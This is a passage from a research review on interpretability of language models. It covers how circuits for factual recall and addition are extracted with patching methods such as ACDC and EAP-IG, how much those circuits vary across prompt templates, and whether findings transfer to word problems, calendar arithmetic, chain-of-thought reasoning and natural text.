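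A model can add numbers in any order, so a sum doesn't require a particular middle result. But to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to find Texas before it can retrieve the capital of Texas, unless it has a direct link from Dallas to Austin. Balesni and colleagues likewise note that models can sometimes solve arithmetic in parallel, whereas the questions in their own study are strictly sequential.

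Greenblatt's results suggest that models do worse when they must use a computed result to recall another fact. Gemini 3 Pro correctly added two recalled numbers in 89% of cases, and Opus 4.5 did so in 86%. When the question asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, their scores fell to 36% and 7%. Looking up the element requires the finished sum, so the model can't do it in parallel with the earlier steps.

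A partial sum of 7 also requires information from two positions in the prompt, whereas Texas is a property of Dallas alone. Studies of single facts found that early layers add many attributes to a name whether or not the prompt requires them, so Texas might be readable at "Dallas" even if the question were about the city's mayor. Finding Texas there is therefore weaker evidence of a two-step calculation than finding a 7 at "5" would be.

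The methods also differ. The addition subgraph shows only which parts the model can do without, so it could miss a partial sum. Biran and colleagues searched the model's states for a name, which shows what can be read from them. Their method would find Texas even if the model formed it but then answered through a shortcut.

Merin's experiments on Qwen2.5 7B reduce this problem because they used patching for both kinds of task. The model stored the unstated country early but not the partial sum, so some of the difference remains even with the same model and general method. This evidence comes from one model and covers only the positions before the last token.

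The two kinds of chain look more alike at the last token. Biran and colleagues could read the bridge there in 34% to 75% of correctly answered questions, depending on the model. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues often found the middle result there too, in problems where some operations have to come before others. Applying the same patches to one model on these problems, plain sums and factual chains would show how much of the contrast comes from the fixed order of the steps and how much from the difference between facts and numbers.

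## Whether the same circuit appears when the prompts change

Many of the findings so far come from one template or a handful of similar ones. If a model uses different components to name capitals or add numbers when the wording changes, a circuit found with one template explains only how the model handles that template. Automatic circuit extraction now lets researchers test this on a large scale, but the extraction itself also makes the circuits vary.

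### From a set of prompts to a circuit

An automatic search treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. An edge joins two nodes when the later one reads the earlier one's output from the residual stream. Pythia-410M, a fairly small model, has 80,581 edges. The researcher supplies prompts, a counterfactual for each, and a measure of the output, such as a logit difference.

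One search method, ACDC, goes through the edges one at a time and replaces each edge's value with the value from the counterfactual run. If this changes the model's output by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the edge.

Testing every edge separately is slow, so a method called EAP-IG estimates all the effects together. It moves the input from the counterfactual prompt to the original in *K* small steps and scores each edge as

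$$\text{score}(e) = (a_e^{K} - a_e^{0}) \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_e^{k}$$

Here *a* is what the edge carries at each step, and *g* is how sensitive the output measure is to *a*. The researcher averages each edge's score over all prompts and keeps the edges whose averages are largest in absolute value.

This formula can rank edges wrongly. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, give an example in which a value rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 in three steps while the sensitivity is 1, 0 and 1. The true contribution is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, but the formula multiplies the total change by the average sensitivity and gives 5/3 × 2/3 = 10/9. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each step's change by that step's sensitivity and adds the results, which gives 2/3. When they repeated the search on four samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits agreed with one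 another at least as well as EAP-IG's.

To score a finished circuit, the researcher fills every edge outside it with counterfactual values. Faithfulness is calculated like the recovery score for patching, but with the circuit's logit difference in place of the patched run's. The score becomes erratic when the full model's logit differences for the two prompts are nearly equal. If they are 0.1 for the original and 0 for the counterfactual, a circuit with a logit difference of 2.1 gets a score of 21, although it is only 2 units away from the full model. Wu and colleagues found errors of this size on single prompts and attribute them to the division rather than to missing edges.

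The search method also affects which circuit a researcher finds. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared EAP-IG with another gradient method, RelP. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 parts with 50 in common score 50/150, or 0.33. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks.

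### Separate circuits for separate sentence patterns

Wu and colleagues extracted a circuit from each of 1,000 prompts written in different templates. In GPT-2 small, on a task about matching verbs to singular or plural nouns, the templates split into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges across groups. They also found that circuits depended on the template in Pythia-160M and in the task about John and Mary.

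One study concludes that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endless ways and each template may use its own circuit. An intervention that works on the tested templates could then fail on a new one. In one example, the researchers applied the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" to the prompt "The teachers the parent". The full model gave correct verb forms 0.12 more probability than incorrect ones. With the borrowed circuit, correct forms received 0.22 less probability than incorrect ones.

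These two prompts differ in the position of the relevant noun as well as in wording. In the first, the verb has to agree with "senators", so attention must bring information from the start of the sentence to the last position. In the second, the verb has to agree with "parent", which is already the last word. The noun that changes in the counterfactual is the last word in six of the fifteen sentence patterns. The split between templates could therefore arise partly because they set the model different tasks. "The capital of France is" and "France's capital is" are more alike in this respect, since both need information from an earlier word.

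### Different edges, same work

Two circuits that share few edges may still work the same way. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether circuits with different edges could replace one another. They used a copying task that shows the model five words, a target word and ten other words, then repeats the first five. The model should answer with the target. The layout stayed the same across five conditions, four that drew words from different frequency bands, from rarer to more common, and one that used a mixed set. They used ACDC to extract three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, 75 in total.

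In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different bands overlapped by 0.366, and repeated extractions from the same band overlapped by 0.385. Most of the variation therefore came from repeating the search on a new sample, so the low overlap between bands is weak evidence of a separate mechanism for rare words.

The edges found in all five conditions kept 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Adding the edges found in three or four conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. Edges found in only one condition also helped with the others. When the researchers added them to the edges shared by all five, accuracy on the other conditions rose 81% to 97% as much as on the condition they came from.

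A likely explanation is that the model has several interchangeable routes. Once ACDC deletes one, it has to keep another, and small differences in the data can determine which one it keeps.

The circuits were not fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands got 92% of the prompts with more common words right, but circuits from the common bands got only 72% of the prompts with rarer words right. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger, but the common-word circuits still seem to lack something needed for some rare-word prompts.

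They also swapped states at the last position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the answer followed the copied state at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism, because these results come from the most effective layer, which was near the end of the network. By then the state may already contain the answer.

Scoring can hide differences between circuits too. When testing a circuit, many studies keep all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit contains any of them. If a head feeds ten later components and the search selected only one of those ten edges, this looser scoring keeps all ten. For the strict core, it inflated accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest, where accuracy rose from about 12% to 97%.

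To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start indicated whether to copy an answer from the prompt or give one from a memorised table. In six of the trained models, removing attention from the last three layers damaged only the copying, and removing the MLPs from those layers damaged only the memorised answers. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated extractions from one rule. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least ones as distinct as these.

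A smaller study of verb agreement used one sentence pattern with nouns of varying frequency, and it also found that circuits with different edges worked across conditions. Wu and colleagues changed the sentence pattern, so the two results don't contradict each other. Replacing "France" with "Burundi" is similar to the frequency experiments, while rewording how a prompt asks for the capital is similar to the template experiment.

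### Sums in figures and in words

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether addition circuits in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct transfer between prompt forms. They used two-number and three-number sums in figures, and three wordings such as "What is the sum of 20 and 40?" They extracted a circuit from 600 prompts of one form and scored it on another. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit did worse than the second form's own circuit by more than the estimated noise.

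Addition circuits transferred in both directions for three of the five pairs of prompt forms compared, and in only one direction for the other two. One of the one-way pairs compared two-number with three-number sums. A circuit for three-number sums also handled two-number sums, but not vice versa, as we would expect if the longer sum needs everything the shorter one does and more. The other four pairs differed only in how they presented the same kind of sum, and three of these transferred both ways. Modest rewording therefore seems to have little effect on the circuit for addition.

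The counterfactuals limit this conclusion. Each was another sum in the same form, such as 27+13 for 10+50, so the search could not find edges that detect a request to add. Those are the edges most likely to differ between "+" and "the sum of". The circuits were also large enough to contain more than one mechanism, with about 50,000 edges each, or 5% of roughly a million.

The researchers demonstrated this problem by mixing sums with prompts about which object is in which box. The table shows the faithfulness of three circuits of the same size:

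| Prompts used to extract the circuit | Score on sums | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half sums, half boxes | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, yet the mixed circuit does well on both. Almost all of its edges also appear in at least one of the other two circuits. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model uses one mechanism for all the prompts in a dataset.

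Addition transferred better than most of the tasks Rai and colleagues studied. Across four tasks and three models, 43 of 136 pairs transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. Those 7 all came from the boxes task and the task about John and Mary.

### Whether removing a circuit harms only its own task

Li and Subramani also included addition, with prompts such as "Compute: 47 + 63 =". Their other tasks were logic, the names task, and three sets of multiple-choice questions, two of them about science. They studied five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, each with two to four billion parameters.

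For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the 10% of components with the highest scores. The task's circuit then consisted of the components that appeared for at least half the prompts. They measured consistency as the share of each prompt's circuit that this common circuit covered. To measure specificity, they removed circuits and calculated

$$\text{gap} = \text{drop from own circuit} - \text{average drop from other tasks' circuits}$$

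Both drops refer to accuracy on the same task, so a gap near zero means that removing another task's circuit does just as much damage. The results with EAP-IG were:

| Parts counted separately | Median consistency | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

At the coarser level, mostly the same components appear for every prompt, but they also appear for other tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were whole MLPs. The tasks may still use different calculations, because each MLP contains thousands of neurons and addition may use different ones from a science question.

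A model could add different pairs of numbers by the same method even when its neurons show low consistency across prompts. A neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180, like the one Nikankin and colleagues found, could matter for 80+75 but not for 47+63, even if the model combines such neurons in the same way for both. The measured consistency also depends on the unit. For addition in Gemma 2 2B, it rose from 4% to 41% when Li and Subramani replaced neurons with features that a separate network had learned for describing the model's states.

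Addition was also an exception at the coarser level. The researchers compared tasks in pairs, this time using only components that appeared for every prompt, and removed those in the addition circuit but not in the other task's circuit. The models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. When the researchers removed the equivalent components for each of the other five tasks, accuracy on other tasks fell about as much as on the task itself, or more. The models therefore seem to have some components that matter much more for addition than for the other tasks, even though the full addition circuit contains many general-purpose ones.

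### What would count as a different mechanism

Whether two prompts use the same mechanism depends on what the model computes, in what order, and how it uses each result. Suppose one attention head carries the 5 in "2+5+1=" to the last token, and a different head carries it when the question is written in words. The circuit diagrams differ, but the model still moves the same digit to the same place and uses it in the same way. If one wording instead made the model add 2 and 5 before using the 1, the mechanism would be different, even if most of the edges in the diagrams were the same.

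To show that a model uses different circuits for two wordings of a prompt, researchers would first need to find that circuits extracted from the two wordings differ more than circuits extracted repeatedly from one wording. Each circuit should also fail on the other wording under strict scoring, since failure in only one direction could mean that one circuit contains the other. Removing the parts unique to one circuit should reduce the model's performance only on the wording that circuit came from.

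Even these tests don't show what information the parts carry. Researchers can test that by copying an intermediate state from one wording into the other. If both wordings store a partial sum, replacing the 7 in "2+5+1=" with a 9 from the other wording should raise the answer from 8 to 10. A failed swap would be less informative, because the model might store the same number in two formats. These swaps are useful even when both wordings produce the same diagram. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues (2026) in which the same head carried different signals for different templates in the names task.

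By these standards, the transfer results give no good evidence that Llama 3.1 8B uses separate mechanisms for the wordings of addition tested so far. None of the four studies tested the recall of single facts such as capitals, and their results on grammar, copying and names may not apply to it. The results on invented facts give some reason to expect that wording matters, since the form of the request can determine whether a model retrieves a fact at all. But Hochman and colleagues found alternative paths for real facts, which suggests that two different diagrams could lead to "Paris" equally well.

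Changing the word order could change the circuit. A model could select the capital at the country's position in "The capital of France is", but only at a later position in "France's capital is", because the word "capital" comes after the country.

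## How far the findings hold on natural tasks

A new template changes only the wording of a synthetic prompt, but natural tasks differ from synthetic prompts in other ways too. A word problem, for example, doesn't name the operation to use, and ordinary text may contradict a fact the model learned in training.

A finding from simple prompts can carry over to natural tasks in three senses. The model may show the same behaviour, for instance by adding 5 and 3 correctly in a story as well as in "5+3=". It may use the same components, so that removing the neurons that matter for "5+3=" also stops it from solving the story. Or the same intervention may have the same effect, so that copying a state that holds an 8 from "5+3=" into a different story makes the model answer 8.

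None of these guarantees the others. A model can solve both forms with different components. It can also use the same components for both and still fail on one because those components receive the wrong numbers.

### A word problem on which the addition subgraph fails

Mamidanna and colleagues found the All-for-One subgraph in Llama 3 8B using sums like A+B+C. They also tested it on other ways of asking for the sum of two numbers, again measuring faithfulness as the subgraph's accuracy on prompts that the full model got right.

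| Prompt | Full model's accuracy | Subgraph's faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| "A+B=" | 96.2% | 0.854 |
| "The sum of A and B is" | 100% | 1.000 |
| "If you add A to B, you will get" | 99.9% | 0.995 |
| "John has A cookies. Jane has B cookies. Together they have" | 99.8% | 0.005 |
| A line of Python that prints a + b | 99.9% | 0.001 |

The full model does well on every form, but the subgraph's scores in the last two rows are no better than guessing. The most common sum of two numbers from 0 to 100 is 100, so always answering 100 would be right about 1% of the time. Subtraction showed the same pattern, with a faithfulness of 0.020 for both the story and the code.

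Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that the model needs additional components to understand stories and code. In the story, those components might pass each number to the word "cookies", where the model could then read it. The subgraph doesn't allow this because only its last token can receive numbers from other positions.

The subgraph probably fails for some reason other than losing the request to add. If the researchers built its early-layer averages from stories with the same wording but different numbers, as they did for bare sums, those averages should still reflect the word "Together".

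### Whether the addition itself changes

In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) traced how an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B solves simple word problems. They generated 3,600 problems from 1,200 varied templates. To solve them, the model has to infer the operation from words such as "buys" or "eats". Information about the operation reached the last token in layers 13 and 14, and information about the numbers reached it in layers 15 and 16. MLPs began to compute the answer at about layer 18.

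To test this order, the researchers copied the last token's state from a story that means 5+3 into one that means 11−7. If the order is right, the answer should depend on the layer:

| Layer copied | What the state should hold | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 13 or 14 | Addition, without the numbers | 11 + 7 = 18 |
| 15 or 16 | Addition and the numbers 5 and 3 | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| 18 | The result | 8 |

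The probability of 18 began to rise at layer 13, peaked at layer 14 and fell at layer 15. The probability of 8 kept rising until about layer 18. In another test, the copied state came from a story that used letters instead of numbers and had the answer x − y. Copying this state into a story about 5+3 made 2 more likely than 8 at around layer 15. Copying worked about as well between unrelated stories as between closely matched ones, so the state seems to represent subtraction in a form that doesn't depend on the wording.

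The numbers reach the last token in the same two layers as in Mamidanna and colleagues' bare sums. The subgraph therefore probably fails on stories more because of the route the numbers take than because of when they arrive.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) compared the neurons that three Llama 3 models use to add when the same calculations are written as bare sums, Python code and word problems. For each form, they ranked the MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards by their effect on the answer, then kept those that ranked highly in all three forms.

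In its late layers, Llama 3 8B relied mostly on these shared neurons for addition and subtraction. The model kept nearly all of its performance when the researchers left a few hundred top-ranked neurons per layer intact and replaced the other MLP neurons in those layers with their average activations. Replacing only the shared neurons quickly reduced performance, while replacing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The researchers left attention and the earlier layers intact, so these results don't conflict with the subgraph's failure. The model appears to process the text of stories and bare sums differently but to use many of the same neurons for the arithmetic.

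Naganna and colleagues also tested calculations that the model solved when they were written as code or a story but got wrong when they were written as a bare arithmetic expression. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the addition and subtraction failures, while copying activations from random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that such failures come from the shared neurons' activations rather than from separate circuits.

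However, the patch covers layers up to the end of the network, where the neurons may already carry the finished answer. It therefore shows that the forms represent the answer in compatible ways, but not that the neurons would have added correctly in the failed run if they had received the right numbers.

The shared neurons don't all behave the same way in every form. Naganna and colleagues sorted them by the patterns they respond to, such as results within a certain range. For addition, 54% of the neurons had exactly the same set of pattern types in all three forms, compared with 24% for subtraction. The model's accuracy can also vary widely between forms. Llama 3.2 1B solved 21% of multiplications written as bare products, 48% written as word problems and 73% written as code.

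### Months, weekdays and hours

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does this even though its states for the months form a circle, with December next to January, and it could reach February by moving halfway round that circle from August.

They showed this by patching both ways, copying only the directions that carry the result. When they copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the expected answer was "February". At layer 18, such patches gave the expected month about as often as the model answers comparable questions correctly without a patch. Patches into questions about weekdays and hours worked at least 40% of the time.

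In the other direction, they copied the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated sum. Such patches produced the expected number (14 in this example) or that number plus 100 in more than 60% of cases, and never produced a month. We would expect this confusion if Fourier features carry the sum, because 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle that Feucht and colleagues found.

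The patches into sums are strong evidence of ordinary addition because they produced different numbers for a sum of 3 and a sum of 15, although both mean March. A state that held only "March" could not have produced different numbers.

Feucht and colleagues also patched from questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October". In 63% of these tests, the patch produced the correct sum, which is 30 in this example. In many of its mistakes, the model had therefore added correctly and failed only to convert the sum into a month.

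Much of the addition depends on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. The researchers used the same criterion to select 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28 for plain sums. Setting the 28 neurons to zero lowered accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%. Setting all the layer's other MLP neurons to zero lowered it only to 86%, mostly because of errors on sums of two large numbers.

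The addition therefore transfers in all three senses. The model is less reliable on months. For offsets of up to one full cycle, it got 82% of month questions right, compared with 92% for weekdays and 97% for hours. The study covers one model and only questions that count forwards, so the model might handle "four months before July" differently. The questions also follow fixed patterns, so they are a new task rather than natural text.

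Some evidence from ordinary text comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. In 2025, researchers found a feature in it that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The feature is also active in academic citations and in tables of astronomical measurements, where the model predicts the minute an observation ends.

For a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted the year 1995. It seems to have added 36 to 1959, a year just before the journal's founding. Replacing the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the prediction to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. But the researchers found these passages by looking for places where the feature was active, so the passages don't show how often the model uses the feature when a text calls for addition.

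### Problems that need written reasoning

GSM8K is a widely used set of school maths problems that each take two to eight steps. Small models fail most of them if they have to answer immediately. Cheng and colleagues tested separately whether models could find the right expression and whether they could calculate its value. Across four models, writing out the steps raised accuracy by an average of 58.7 percentage points when the expression was given, but by only 6.7 points when models had to write the expression themselves, with letters in place of numbers. So calculation is the greater obstacle when a model has to answer immediately. Even so, Llama 3 8B found the right expression for fewer than half of the problems.

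In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) used patching to study what the written steps contribute. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B solve 1,319 GSM8K problems with written reasoning. They then copied the hidden state of one token from that reasoning to the last position of a prompt that asked for only the answer to the same problem, and let the model continue.

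| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with written reasoning | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Correct when asked for only the answer | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Correct with at least one patch | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The patches even worked for nearly all the problems where the written reasoning ended in a wrong answer. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that individual states often hold enough information to solve the problem.

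But the last row reports the best of many patches. The experiment covered about half of the layers, so 150 tokens of reasoning in a 32-layer model would give about 2,400 patches. Averaged over groups of layers, a patch succeeded between 20% and 34% of the time.

Many patches may also have worked by making the model write out its steps despite the instruction not to. In Llama, 62.5% of patched runs that produced full written reasoning were correct, compared with 10.8% of those that gave only a final answer. Consistent with this, states from verbs led to full reasoning more often than states from the numbers in a calculation, and they also succeeded more often (42% versus 13%). When the model was limited to fewer than 25 tokens after the patch, states from late in the reasoning worked best, probably because they were closest to the answer.

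When the researchers replaced the successful states with random vectors of the same length, only 20.7% of the patches still worked, so the content of the states matters. This control doesn't show whether the states supply information about the problem or only make the model more likely to write out steps. A state from the reasoning for a different problem would be a better test, because it should still encourage the model to write out steps but without supplying information about the original problem.

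The findings on bare sums could also be more relevant when a model writes out its reasoning. A line such as "16 − 3 =" in a model's own solution looks much like a prompt from a probe dataset, so the model may well complete it in the same way. But experiments on bare sums can't show how the model decides to subtract 3 from 16 at that point.

### Real facts that models fail to recall

Most patching studies of recall keep only the facts a model gets right. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) also examined the failures, using 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They wanted to distinguish facts a model had never learned from facts it had learned but couldn't recall.

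To test whether a model had learned a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the answer and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. To test recall, they left out the passage and asked about the fact in both directions, with two wordings of each question. For example, they asked where Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

By this measure, leading models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had learned 95% to 98% of the facts. But they failed to recall 26% to 34% when they had to answer without reasoning first. When models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had learned but couldn't recall directly.

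The scoring accounts for part of this gap. A model needed only one success with the passage to count as having learned a fact, but had to pass all four questions to count as recalling it. A model with an independent 92% chance of passing each question would pass all four for 72% of the facts.

The scoring can't explain why rare facts were so much harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had learned 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and recalled 84.6% of those. It had learned 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed fifth and recalled 63.3% of those. GPT-5 also recalled fewer learned facts when the question reversed the order of the original text (74%) than when it kept that order (82.9%).

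Calderon and colleagues found that rewording a question made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. In Jang and colleagues' experiments on invented capitals, replacing "is" with a colon could make a small model fail almost completely. But rewording ordinary questions, as Calderon and colleagues did, is a milder change, and large models have seen many kinds of question in training.

These results describe behaviour, so they don't show which components fail. Patching could help identify them. If copying the last token's state from the original passage into a question the model got wrong restored the answer, researchers could test which layers and positions matter, as Jang and colleagues did for invented facts. The copied state might already contain the answer, so researchers would also need to try states from passages about other subjects.

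Natural text often states the fact being asked for, which adds another complication. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) tested two models on prompts that say a dog is called Pepper and then ask for the dog's name. The paired prompt used the name Rocky. Copying the state at "dog" in the question had no effect in any layer, but copying the state at the name fully restored "Pepper" until the late layers. In recall of a trained fact, by contrast, the state at the subject matters most in the early and middle layers. If a passage gives a false capital for France, both the passage and the trained fact may supply an answer, and prompts with only one of these sources can't show which would determine the output.

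### Circuits in unscripted sentences

The patching studies closest to ordinary text are about grammar. Kumon and Yanaka took 20 sentences with embedded questions from a collection of English web text and repeated their patching experiments on Pythia 1B. They report that the results matched those from their templates.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They studied how Pythia 1B predicts "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet", and found a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. They then tested the circuit on 80 examples from Wikipedia, writing a matching singular or plural version of each by hand.

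| Test | Templates | Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of preference for the right verb when averages replace the circuit's activations | 78% | 73% |
| Shift towards the other verb when the circuit's activations come from the paired sentence | 83% | 82% |

The values in the second row are relative to the shift from changing the sentence itself. So both the components and the effect of the intervention carried over to text not written for the experiment. But the circuit failed on templates with an adverb added at the end, perhaps because the model then has to predict the verb from a different kind of word. A circuit can therefore work well on one sample of natural sentences and fail after a small change that the sample rarely includes.

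Grammar is easier to test with paired text than facts are, because almost any sentence with a singular subject has a plural version that differs in a word or two. But changing the country in a natural passage about France would often make the rest of the passage false, so the two versions would differ in more than the country.

### Adding one difficulty at a time

When a finding fails on a natural task, the cause is hard to identify because the task differs from the original prompts in many ways. A better test would start with a simple prompt and add one feature at a time. Each new prompt would still have a partner that differs in one item:

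| Feature added | Example | Change in the paired prompt | Expected change in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the operation | "John has 5 cookies. He buys 3 cookies. He now has" | "eats" for "buys" | 8 to 2 |
| Ambiguity | "Georgia borders Armenia. The capital of Georgia is" | "Alabama" for "Armenia" | Tbilisi to Atlanta |
| Long context | Ten pages of a novel, then "5+3=" | 6 for 5 | 8 to 9 |
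| Several tokens of output | "4217+3586=" | 5217 for 4217 | 7803 to 8803 |
| Competing sources | "The guide says France's capital is Lyon. The capital of France is" | "Nice" for "Lyon" | Lyon to Nice if the model follows the guide, otherwise Paris both times |
| Written reasoning | "16 − 3 =" within the model's own solution | 17 for 16 throughout | 13 to 14 |

At every stage, researchers would measure all three kinds of transfer by recording accuracy, removing the components found with the simple prompt, and copying an intermediate state from the simple prompt into the new one. Using the same numbers and countries throughout would keep the facts and sums equally difficult. Repeating the measurements on fresh samples of simple prompts would show how much the results vary by chance.

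The pattern of results would help locate a change in the model's computation. Suppose the model solves the cookie story, and removing the 28 neurons in layer 18 harms its performance on the story as much as on the bare sum. Suppose also that copying a result from a bare sum into the story works, but blocking the last token from reading the two numbers directly hurts only the bare sum. The model would then be using the same addition step in the story but getting the numbers by a different route.

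Some features of natural tasks need their own controls. In a long context, the surrounding text should be the same in both prompts and include other numbers the model could pick up by mistake. When sources compete, researchers should patch the stated city and the country separately, since the dog experiment suggests that stated and remembered facts take different routes through the model. When the model writes out its reasoning, they should limit how much it can write after a patch and also patch in states from other problems.

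An answer with several tokens needs a separate patch before each token, because the model may calculate some digits only after writing others. Open-ended text may have no single right answer to score. For this case, *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) proposes a form of patching that uses the model's own response instead of a fixed correct answer.

Testing features separately can miss problems that appear only when features are combined. For example, a long context may do no harm until it contains a second capital for France. The last stages should therefore combine features, first in pairs and then in unscripted problems such as those in GSM8K. The partners for these problems should be written by hand, as Yao and colleagues did for Wikipedia sentences.
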